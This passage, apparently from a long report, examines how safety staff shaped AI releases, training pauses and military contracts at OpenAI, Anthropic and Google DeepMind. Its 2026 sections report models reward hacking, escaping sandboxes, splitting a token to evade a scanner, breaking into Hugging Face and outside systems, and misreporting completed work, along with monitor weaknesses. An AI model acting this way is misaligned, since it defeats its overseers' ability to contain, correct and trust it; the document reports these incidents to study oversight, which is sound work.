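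OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was distributing the work across the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and that delaying releases to meet the company's safety bar was fine. The passages Axios quoted contain no figure for computing power and no explanation of what happened to the 20%.

The wording of the promise would have made a breach difficult to prove. "Secured to date" fixed the total as of July 2023, while the company kept buying more. "Over four years" set no amount for any one year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing work by that July. The team's 20% share would be 20 units, or an average of 5 a year. If the company used 250 units the next year, the team's 5 units would be 2% of the total. A researcher who had understood the promise as a fifth of the company's machines would feel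 cheated, but an executive could call that full compliance, and could even defend a smaller amount by promising more in the fourth year.

There is no evidence that OpenAI's executives relied on this reading. But OpenAI could easily have written a better promise, one that set a number of chips for each quarter and required a report to the board on how many the team used. The team could see its shortage from day to day, but the public had only the announcement. OpenAI had named no consequence for falling short, so Leike's remaining option was to leave and say why.

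His departure somewhat embarrassed OpenAI, and the company's leaders had to spend a weekend reassuring people, but it did not get the remaining researchers their computers. Later in 2024 OpenAI also dissolved Campbell's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AI with human-level general abilities. The company offered the team's members a chance to find other jobs there. Campbell testified that she saw none in which she could do the work she cared about, so she resigned.

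### GPT-4o and the week of testing

Leike resigned in the same week that OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech. The safety staff wanted enough time to run a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, but company leaders had already set a May launch date, and the staff got about a week for the tests.

According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported in July 2024, citing three unnamed sources, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to hurry. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

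An unnamed representative of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave an account between these two. The representative said that the team had completed all the tests, but on a compressed schedule that was not the best way to do it, and that OpenAI was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". According to the Sun Journal, the representative also said that the team had the full support of top executives. The admission about the schedule is fairly strong evidence because it came from someone the company had put forward to defend itself. The claim of support is weaker evidence because a company representative would be expected to make it.

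The week covered only part of the testing. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes more than 100 outside testers who tried versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release. Around 50 outside experts had tested GPT-4 over six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s red team* (2023). OpenAI could therefore truthfully claim extensive testing even though its own staff rushed the tests for the gravest dangers. Months of outside testing on early versions can find many problems, but it cannot replace a final check of the released version, because a model may gain abilities late in training.

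OpenAI had tied the launch to a date instead of a test result. A team that finds something alarming two days before a launch must ask executives to cancel an event they have already announced, based on evidence the team has had no time to check. Ethics staff at other companies had described this situation to Ahlawat and colleagues, and OpenAI's safety framework, which set no minimum testing time, did not prevent it.

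OpenAI went ahead with the main launch of GPT-4o but postponed its new voice feature until the autumn, attributing the delay to continuing safety tests. This annoyed customers who had expected the feature at once. Executives apparently found it easier to delay one feature for a few months than to delay the whole release.

### Two releases in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 under the label "experimental" and published its safety report weeks later, as Fortune reported in April. An AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome". Developers normally publish such a report at launch, so its absence was easy to notice. The label made the delay easier to defend, because a company can say that an experimental version is not yet a full release, even when many people are using it. Critics who had noticed the missing report could criticise its contents once Google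 published it.

OpenAI's open-weight model is the clearest example in these years of a release delayed for safety. People can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so the developer cannot withdraw it if a danger appears later. In July 2025, days before the planned release, Altman announced that OpenAI needed time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas. The company released the model on 5 August.

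Safety staff may well have asked for the delay, since no one else seems likely to have done so. But Altman did not say they had, and no employee has publicly claimed credit. The request would also have been easier to grant than most, because OpenAI was giving the model away and a few weeks' delay cost it little revenue. Executives could also see that a mistake would be permanent.

### Who could see a breach, and what followed

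| Case | Who could see a breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's sale | People at the two companies who knew the contract | Google executives took over most of the ethics review; talks on autonomy failed |
| GPT-2 | Anyone who looked for the download | OpenAI kept its condition for nine months |
| India test | Staff at both companies, and later OpenAI's directors | No known penalty for Microsoft; one of the reasons for Altman's dismissal a year later |
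| GPT-4 Turbo | Executives who asked the lawyers | Evidence for the directors, then testimony in court |
| Computing pledge | The team and OpenAI's executives | The team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it |
| GPT-4o | Testers and executives | The launch went ahead; OpenAI said it would rethink its procedure |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anyone who looked for the safety report | Criticism, and a late report |
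| Open-weight model | Anyone who knew the announced date | OpenAI tested for longer and released the model in August |

OpenAI carried out the two delays that the public could watch, for GPT-2 and the open-weight model. Most of the promises that only insiders could check were poorly kept. Publicity probably helps make companies keep their word, but these cases are limited evidence of that. OpenAI gave up little in the two public delays and had chosen to announce them. The private cases may also be unrepresentative, since outsiders would not know if the Deployment Safety Board had quietly held up several dangerous features in 2023.

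A breach did more damage to the company when the person who saw it could also penalize the company for it. Toner could check Altman's claim about the approvals and had a vote on whether he kept his job. Leike could see that his team was short of computing power, but all he could withhold was his own work. The testers of GPT-4o knew better than anyone how much time they had lost, but they had no way to stop the launch.

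Former employees and directors, or people who would not give their names, supplied nearly all of the damaging evidence. Current staff, and for a time many former staff, had good reason to stay silent. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned. Fortune reported in 2024 that the safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his equity to avoid being bound by the agreement. Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's equity, that the provision should never have existed, and that he had not known about it.

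This silence delays disclosure. The public learned of GPT-4o's compressed tests about two months after the launch, and Murati's sworn account of the legal advice came two and a half years after the events. Both disclosures came too late to change the releases they concerned.

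## Pauses, restricted releases and a shelved model in 2026

Unnamed sources revealed how OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o, but OpenAI and Anthropic announced most of their 2026 delays themselves, often within weeks. The companies explained in some detail what went wrong and what engineers fixed, but rarely identified who asked for a pause or which executive ordered it. OpenAI signed its main posts about the delays only with the company's name.

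The decisions also differed in how much the companies gave up. A restriction lets a company release a model while limiting who can use it or what it will do. A delay postpones training, testing or release. A cancellation ends the plan to release a particular model.

| Decision in 2026 | Kind | Stated trigger | What had to happen first | Length and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from the public, April | Restriction | Cybersecurity concerns | Unclear | Partners still had special access to a later Mythos model in August |
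| Anthropic freezes its training environments, April | Delay | Faulty tasks appeared faster than staff could vet them | Staff recertify every repaired task | About a month |
| OpenAI pauses internal use of a long-running model | Delay | The model got around restrictions | New tests, training and monitoring | Length unclear; limited access restored by July |
| OpenAI pauses training, July and August | Delay | The Hugging Face attack and early results for Astra | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
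| Anthropic pauses cyber tests and risky training, summer | Delay | Claude models entered real computer systems | Better isolation and live monitoring | Several weeks; some training still on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's cyber features, September | Restriction | A Critical rating | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient | Testers first, then more defenders |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | Delay | A research model reached the internet | Escape tests and repairs | 11 days; ended on 1 October |
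| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Cancellation | Worse results on honesty and staying within its authority | Nothing, since OpenAI dropped this version | GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| Anthropic delays its next model's training, November | Delay | A higher safety standard, with no incident | Better security and alignment, as judged by Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January |

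### Anthropic's freeze and its security drive

According to a later Gizmodo article, Anthropic said in early April that it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. By August, some partners had access to Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, while ordinary customers used safeguarded models such as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which gives these details, does not cover who argued for withholding Mythos Preview or whether staff had to review it before their colleagues began using it.

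The post does describe an intervention during the model's training. In February, staff saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task. Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the tasks.

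By spring, such repairs were no longer enough. Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and is scored, faster than its staff could check them. It also discovered that in some runs it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. Doing so could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April the company froze all changes to the environments for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated each one only after someone had fixed it.

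Anthropic later tested whether faulty tasks matter this much by training a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its restrictions and attack other organisations' systems. None of the other models Anthropic tested, including several it had released, behaved as badly. Anthropic chose the 80 environments because they were faulty, so the experiment does not show how much damage an ordinary share of faulty tasks would do. It still gives staff a better argument for the next freeze than a general worry about quality.

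Anthropic's security team won even more that April, when it directed a company-wide effort that took precedence over other work, including research. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Few safety staff have obtained so much, but the team was partly protecting the company's most valuable property from theft, so executives had their own reasons to agree.

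### Tests that the safeguards did not cover

OpenAI had meanwhile restricted its own employees' use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong during a limited internal trial. The model was told to post some results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and published them on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it where the scanner would not detect it.

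OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model could reach on its machine, but it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, though the people who graded the model's failures may have worked closely with those who wanted it back. The post does not give the length of the pause.

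The better monitoring did not cover every activity. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and its most advanced training runs. In July, its agents escaped a sealed sandbox through an unknown flaw while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and broke into Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that they used stolen credentials and a second unknown flaw, in Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its models were responsible. OpenAI later invited the evaluator METR to investigate. The company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

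Anthropic found a similar gap. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, it announced on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Internet access had been left open by mistake in an outside company's test environment, and Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in another test. Anthropic conceded that its spring security drive had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

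Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber tests. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company said it needed time to install live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Before outside testers could resume, Anthropic asked them to check that each sandbox was sealed, have the model try to escape under supervision, and confirm that every task had a solution. They also had to state the limits of each exercise in the instructions and monitor the model continuously. The tests had resumed by the time Anthropic published its post on 31 August, but some training remained on hold.

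Pausing tests is an awkward remedy for safety staff, because they lose evidence about the next model while other employees may continue to develop it. Anthropic also admitted in a later assessment that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, so requiring the model to pass them would not have stopped its release. The company has since added a deliberately broken hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to test whether a model accepts failure or looks for a solution outside the exercise.

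### OpenAI's conditions for restarting in August

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face attack by stopping its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. Staff then examined each activity separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to gather evidence that the models behaved as intended.

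OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new requirements. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that examine its actions and reasoning. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. The teams have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

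This rule reverses the usual burden of proof, because the people who want to continue must show that the alarm is false. It nearly gives staff the power to stop a single run, although the post leaves open whether an executive could order a restart. A possible weakness is that reviewers may wrongly dismiss an alarm. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives, and the faulty tasks stayed in use.

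OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many of its activities were still paused on 18 August. It moved safety research to the new systems first, which mattered because the pause had also interrupted some work that safety staff needed to do before training could resume.

### Astra's Critical rating and its release

The second reason for the August slowdown was a test result. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and announced this the next day. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised stricter isolation and monitoring of all of Astra's work as an agent. Only the internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls had to stop.

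The *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had not yet settled on Astra's rating, and it was writing the stricter controls while it applied them. Activities that already complied could continue, so a safety employee who expected "halt" to mean stopping all work on Astra would have been disappointed. The threshold still clearly delayed the company. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

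By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating and decided that Astra was safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for both conclusions. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. The answers might have leaked into its training, so staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

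The evidence for the safeguards was good but less conclusive. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of the time, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one attempt in twelve got past the model itself, before any other filter was applied. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol went after decoy targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, unless Astra behaved better because it recognised the test.

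OpenAI released Astra that month but limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. More defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI could therefore sell the model while withholding the ability that had triggered the rating, which cost it much less than keeping back the whole model. In a September policy statement, OpenAI added that Astra had needed to pass a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal deployment. An evaluation at that stage lets safety staff object before colleagues depend on a model.

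Staff objections did not prevail on monitorability, meaning how far a model's written reasoning lets humans see what it is doing and why. OpenAI said Astra's monitorability had fallen substantially. Understanding AI attributes part of the fall to a design in which the model passes information through some of its layers more than once before writing anything. Three researchers who later lost their jobs had raised concerns about monitorability inside the company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, shared the general worry but replied that Astra's computation before each piece of text was at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's. OpenAI had listed monitoring of the model's reasoning among Astra's safeguards, so the fall weakened a protection the release relied on.

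### Eleven days in September

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models.

This time OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It made repairs, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training and internal use on 1 October.

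OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had described other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier that year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that one of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

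The second pause shows how hard it is to write a good restart condition. OpenAI had met its new requirements in August, but a model still found a gap in the isolation. By November it had adopted a simpler rule that frontier training would have no live internet access. An inspector could check this rule more easily than a promise of adequate isolation, and a breach would be harder to explain away.

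### The model OpenAI dropped

Safety staff had their clearest success of the year with GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, sometimes misreporting what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe.

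OpenAI said the September pause did not cover the model. The company had measured the two problems and a senior safety employee explained them publicly, but the report does not include a score the model had to reach. So it is unclear whether a rule blocked the release or the researchers persuaded someone to block it. It is also unclear who made the final decision.

According to thezvi, Altman described the decision on CNBC as fairly routine, because the model would not have been good for users. That may also be true, since customers do not want an assistant that lies about finished work or takes actions they never approved. A product manager could have opposed the release for commercial reasons. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, an outsider cannot tell whether staff changed the boss's mind or the boss already agreed. Either way, the researchers supplied the evidence, and without it executives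 might have released a model they later regretted.

Cancelling one version was a moderate setback for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a recent model, although thezvi thought Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was ahead at the time. OpenAI also kept the base model, hoping to train it further for later versions. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026). Customers therefore got the next improvement later than planned.

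### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills on 24 November that the company had delayed a model's main training, but gave no dates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the dates six days later. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

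Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied, so nobody outside the company could show that it had restarted too early. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post saw more substance in another measure Amodei had described, which was moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work.

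Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company went public. Other news may have moved the price, and one day is little evidence. But safety staff at other companies could cite the rise as an apparent counterexample when an executive claims that investors would punish any delay.

The leak to Axios cannot have caused this delay, because Anthropic had already ordered it when the article appeared. Worried employees may have argued for the delay earlier. Many of them, and some senior leaders, had signed a letter over the summer calling for coordination on the pace of development. Amodei credits nobody for the delay in his account.

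### What brought the decisions about

Incidents explain the timing of most of the pauses. After an incident, safety staff can point to a loss that has already happened, which ethics workers such as James, the intern who had to prove that inaction would cost his company more, could never do. But an incident does not determine how long a pause should last or what engineers must repair. Safety and security staff very probably had most influence when those requirements were written. The companies' accounts leave out the internal arguments.

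A measured threshold slowed Astra, and OpenAI's framework gave staff a rule to cite. But the test result came while the company was still repairing its systems after the Hugging Face attack, and executives might have acted more slowly at a calmer time.

Outside pressure probably contributed to the pauses, but nobody seems to have ordered one. US lawmakers called for new controls in August, and Rep. Lieu's office promoted a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the Astra delay. California's lawsuit came in November, too late to explain any of OpenAI's pauses. But executives may have expected lawsuits and regulation after the July attack and acted partly to avoid them.

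The August pause is also hard to credit to newly powerful safety staff at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed four people who had recently left and who held, or had once held, senior ethics and safety roles, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Their departures may have alarmed executives, or the remaining staff may have had less support. Toner, the former director, saw the pause as a good sign. In her view, what matters is that developers give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether or not they do so by choice.

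The evidence on Meta is even thinner. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, attributed a delay of one of the company's Muse models to safety and security. In early August Meta had disclosed that a Muse model broke into another company's systems during a test, after a misconfiguration gave it internet access. The incident may have led to the delay, but the timing alone does not prove it, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether safety staff had asked for more time.

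### From a condition on release to a condition on training

OpenAI published its proposal for safety cases in reinforcement learning on 29 September, the day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as a method from safety-critical industries that supports a decision to deploy a system. OpenAI wants to use the method earlier, for the decision to continue training.

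It is harder to show that a model is safe during training than before release. Suppose safety staff require a model to make no escape attempts in 1,000 test tasks. Before release, they can test the finished version and then prevent anyone from changing it. During training, the model keeps changing, so one that passes on Monday may behave differently by Friday. Staff therefore have to repeat the tests, watch the model in between and be able to return to an earlier copy, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of work.

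A training condition also guards against harm a model can cause before it has any customers, whereas release conditions deal largely with what customers might do with it. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models, so the company could keep training a model rated High while staff worked on the protections for its launch. Breaches during training are also harder for the public to notice because no product appears.

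OpenAI's proposal has three technical parts. Developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour, contain the model while it trains, and monitor what it does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the details:

- Developers track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further training.
- Automated graders cannot see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so training does not teach it to disguise that reasoning.
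- The company stores records of agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter.
- A live monitor alerts an employee on call and automatically pauses a run before it causes harm.

The rules on dissent and approval may matter more to safety staff. According to thezvi's summary, the documentation would include dissents, in which colleagues explain how the run could go wrong, and approvals from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If a run needed all three approvals, the head of safety could block it by refusing to sign. That power would be stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's right to recommend, unless the chief executive could overrule or replace her. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff to the list of approvers, so that the decision does not depend on one level of management. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident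 even when a safeguard stops it.

The proposal does not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI also acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour. By 18 November the company said it had introduced a safety case process. Employees could now cite that statement if a run began without a safety case, but they would still need to know how complete a case must be before someone may approve it.

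OpenAI has since argued that such conditions should bind its rivals as well. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. In September, OpenAI had disclosed a substantial fall in Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway. A strict version of the proposal could have stopped the next training run because of the same finding.

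## Petitions, resignations and dismissals

OpenAI and Anthropic did not credit any employee when they announced their 2026 delays. Public protests leave a clearer record, because a petition puts a demand in writing on a known date and anyone can compare it with what the company did next. But that record omits disputes that employees settled privately, and many of the protesters were engineers and researchers without safety jobs. Several of the largest protests were about military contracts, and in those staff also wanted conditions on how others used their models.

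### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for target selection. Thousands of employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology, and several resigned. Management refused at first, then decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

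Google also published AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This was narrower than the promise the petitioners wanted, since Google could still do other work for the military. Still, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the principles led Google to drop its bid that same year for a $10 billion contract separate from Maven.

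The pledge lasted less than seven years. On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-authored a post announcing new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. He later told staff that the principles had not changed, and argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. Google now judges a project by whether its benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Employees who object to a project can no longer point to those bans, and have to win an argument that its benefits fall short of that standard. OpenAI's staff lost a similar advantage when the company rewrote its release condition in 2025.

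The protest also had unintended consequences. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google responded by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made later protests harder to organise. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after staff protests eight years earlier.

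### Google's staff try again

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

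Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, tried to keep Google from accepting the terms Anthropic had refused. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned, but might listen to a few people it could not replace. So he organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed within a day or two.

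Dean then signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that Google employees' participation made some officials more worried that Google might back out of a deal. That may have slowed the negotiations but did not end them.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for the contract. It ruled out targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, but permitted uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist, would advise on contracts. Turner expected resistance from Google Cloud, the division that sells to the government, so he gave it two of the seats and limited any delay to ten days. Executives could overrule the body, but Google would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all its AI employees. He included some provisions that he expected to lose in negotiation.

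The proposal would have given staff the right to review, with unusually good visibility, but no power to stop what they reviewed. Hassabis asked two senior policy employees to evaluate it. They referred Turner to their subordinates, who warned him that an answer would take months. Google signed its deal before he received one. Turner acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about.

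On 27 April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Hours earlier, more than 600 employees had asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The agreement states that the models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and should not be used for them. Experts told Fortune that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

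Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. A spokesperson later said the company reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process and forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns, according to *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* (Financial Express).

The 2018 protesters had several advantages that their successors lacked. Technology companies were not laying off engineers in large numbers, and staff could organise on internal mailing lists. Google could also give up Maven without much risk to the rest of its business. By April 2026 OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted similar terms, so a refusal by Google would not have denied the Pentagon a model. Executives had also seen what happened to Anthropic. To use the terms of the invented negotiation over a launch date, staff could threaten Google with about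 the same loss as before, but giving in to them would have harmed the company much more than in 2018.

Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an internal ethics review, which Turner accepts as evidence that the review sometimes works. But he objects that reviewers can weigh the harm of a drone project because they know what the drones are for, whereas under a contract for any lawful purpose they may never learn how the military uses the model.

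### What OpenAI renegotiated

OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, but announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline in February. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

It is hard to tell how much OpenAI gained by renegotiating its contract. In May, the contract seemed to Bullock to include some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance and, unlike Google's, not to require the company to remove safeguards. But OpenAI had published only a small part of the text, and he warned that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. He was also comparing OpenAI's terms with Google's rather than with OpenAI's own earlier terms.

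An employee who suspected a breach would have few options. The contract is between OpenAI and the government, and employees cannot normally enforce their employer's agreement with a customer. They might not hear of a breach on a classified network. OpenAI could complain or withdraw its service, but it would be confronting a customer that had just blacklisted a competitor. Enforcement therefore still depends on the executives whom the staff protested against.

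### From petitions to a union

DeepMind's London staff then tried to gain a permanent bargaining position. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 employees (Fortune, 2026). The employees' main demand was that neither the US Department of Defense nor the Israeli military use Google's AI. According to Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google’s Pentagon Partnership*, they also wanted Google to restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body, and let employees refuse projects on moral grounds.

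DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediation body instead (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that handles union recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, a union official complained that management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while DeepMind's spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

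By 1 December the staff expected to vote soon. According to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, the company now argues that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. If that argument succeeds, staff could win the ballot and still have no right to bargain over military contracts.

Steinhorn's article is sympathetic to the organisers, but it gives a plausible reason for their confidence. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and the company has avoided layoffs for years because it worries about losing them. A union could combine many separate threats to quit into one threat to stop work, which employees could carry out without giving up their jobs. None of the organisers claimed a strike was close.

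### The right to criticise an employer

Protesters also need to be able to speak without losing their savings. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to accept four principles:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by withholding money they had earned
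- to provide an anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism, so long as employees protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had made its best-known concession before the letter appeared. In May 2024, after press reports, Altman disowned the equity provision, and the company told most former employees that it would no longer hold them to their promises not to criticise it. The letter followed less than two weeks later. One of its signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given up his equity to keep his freedom to speak, so some signatories probably contributed to the change before they wrote the letter. OpenAI also already had an anonymous hotline when the letter appeared.

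Anthropic's later promises on anonymous reporting and non-disparagement agreements cover much of the first principle and part of the second, but the signatories also wanted a way to report concerns to regulators and an independent organisation. The fourth principle was the most demanding, because it would have let employees publish company secrets if they decided that internal channels had failed. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's safety framework allows this.

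Sofia Liguori, a London research engineer who worked on electricity grids at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, distinguishes her reasons from speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. When Liguori left, she published her employment agreement, which barred her from expressing negative opinions about DeepMind for the rest of her life.

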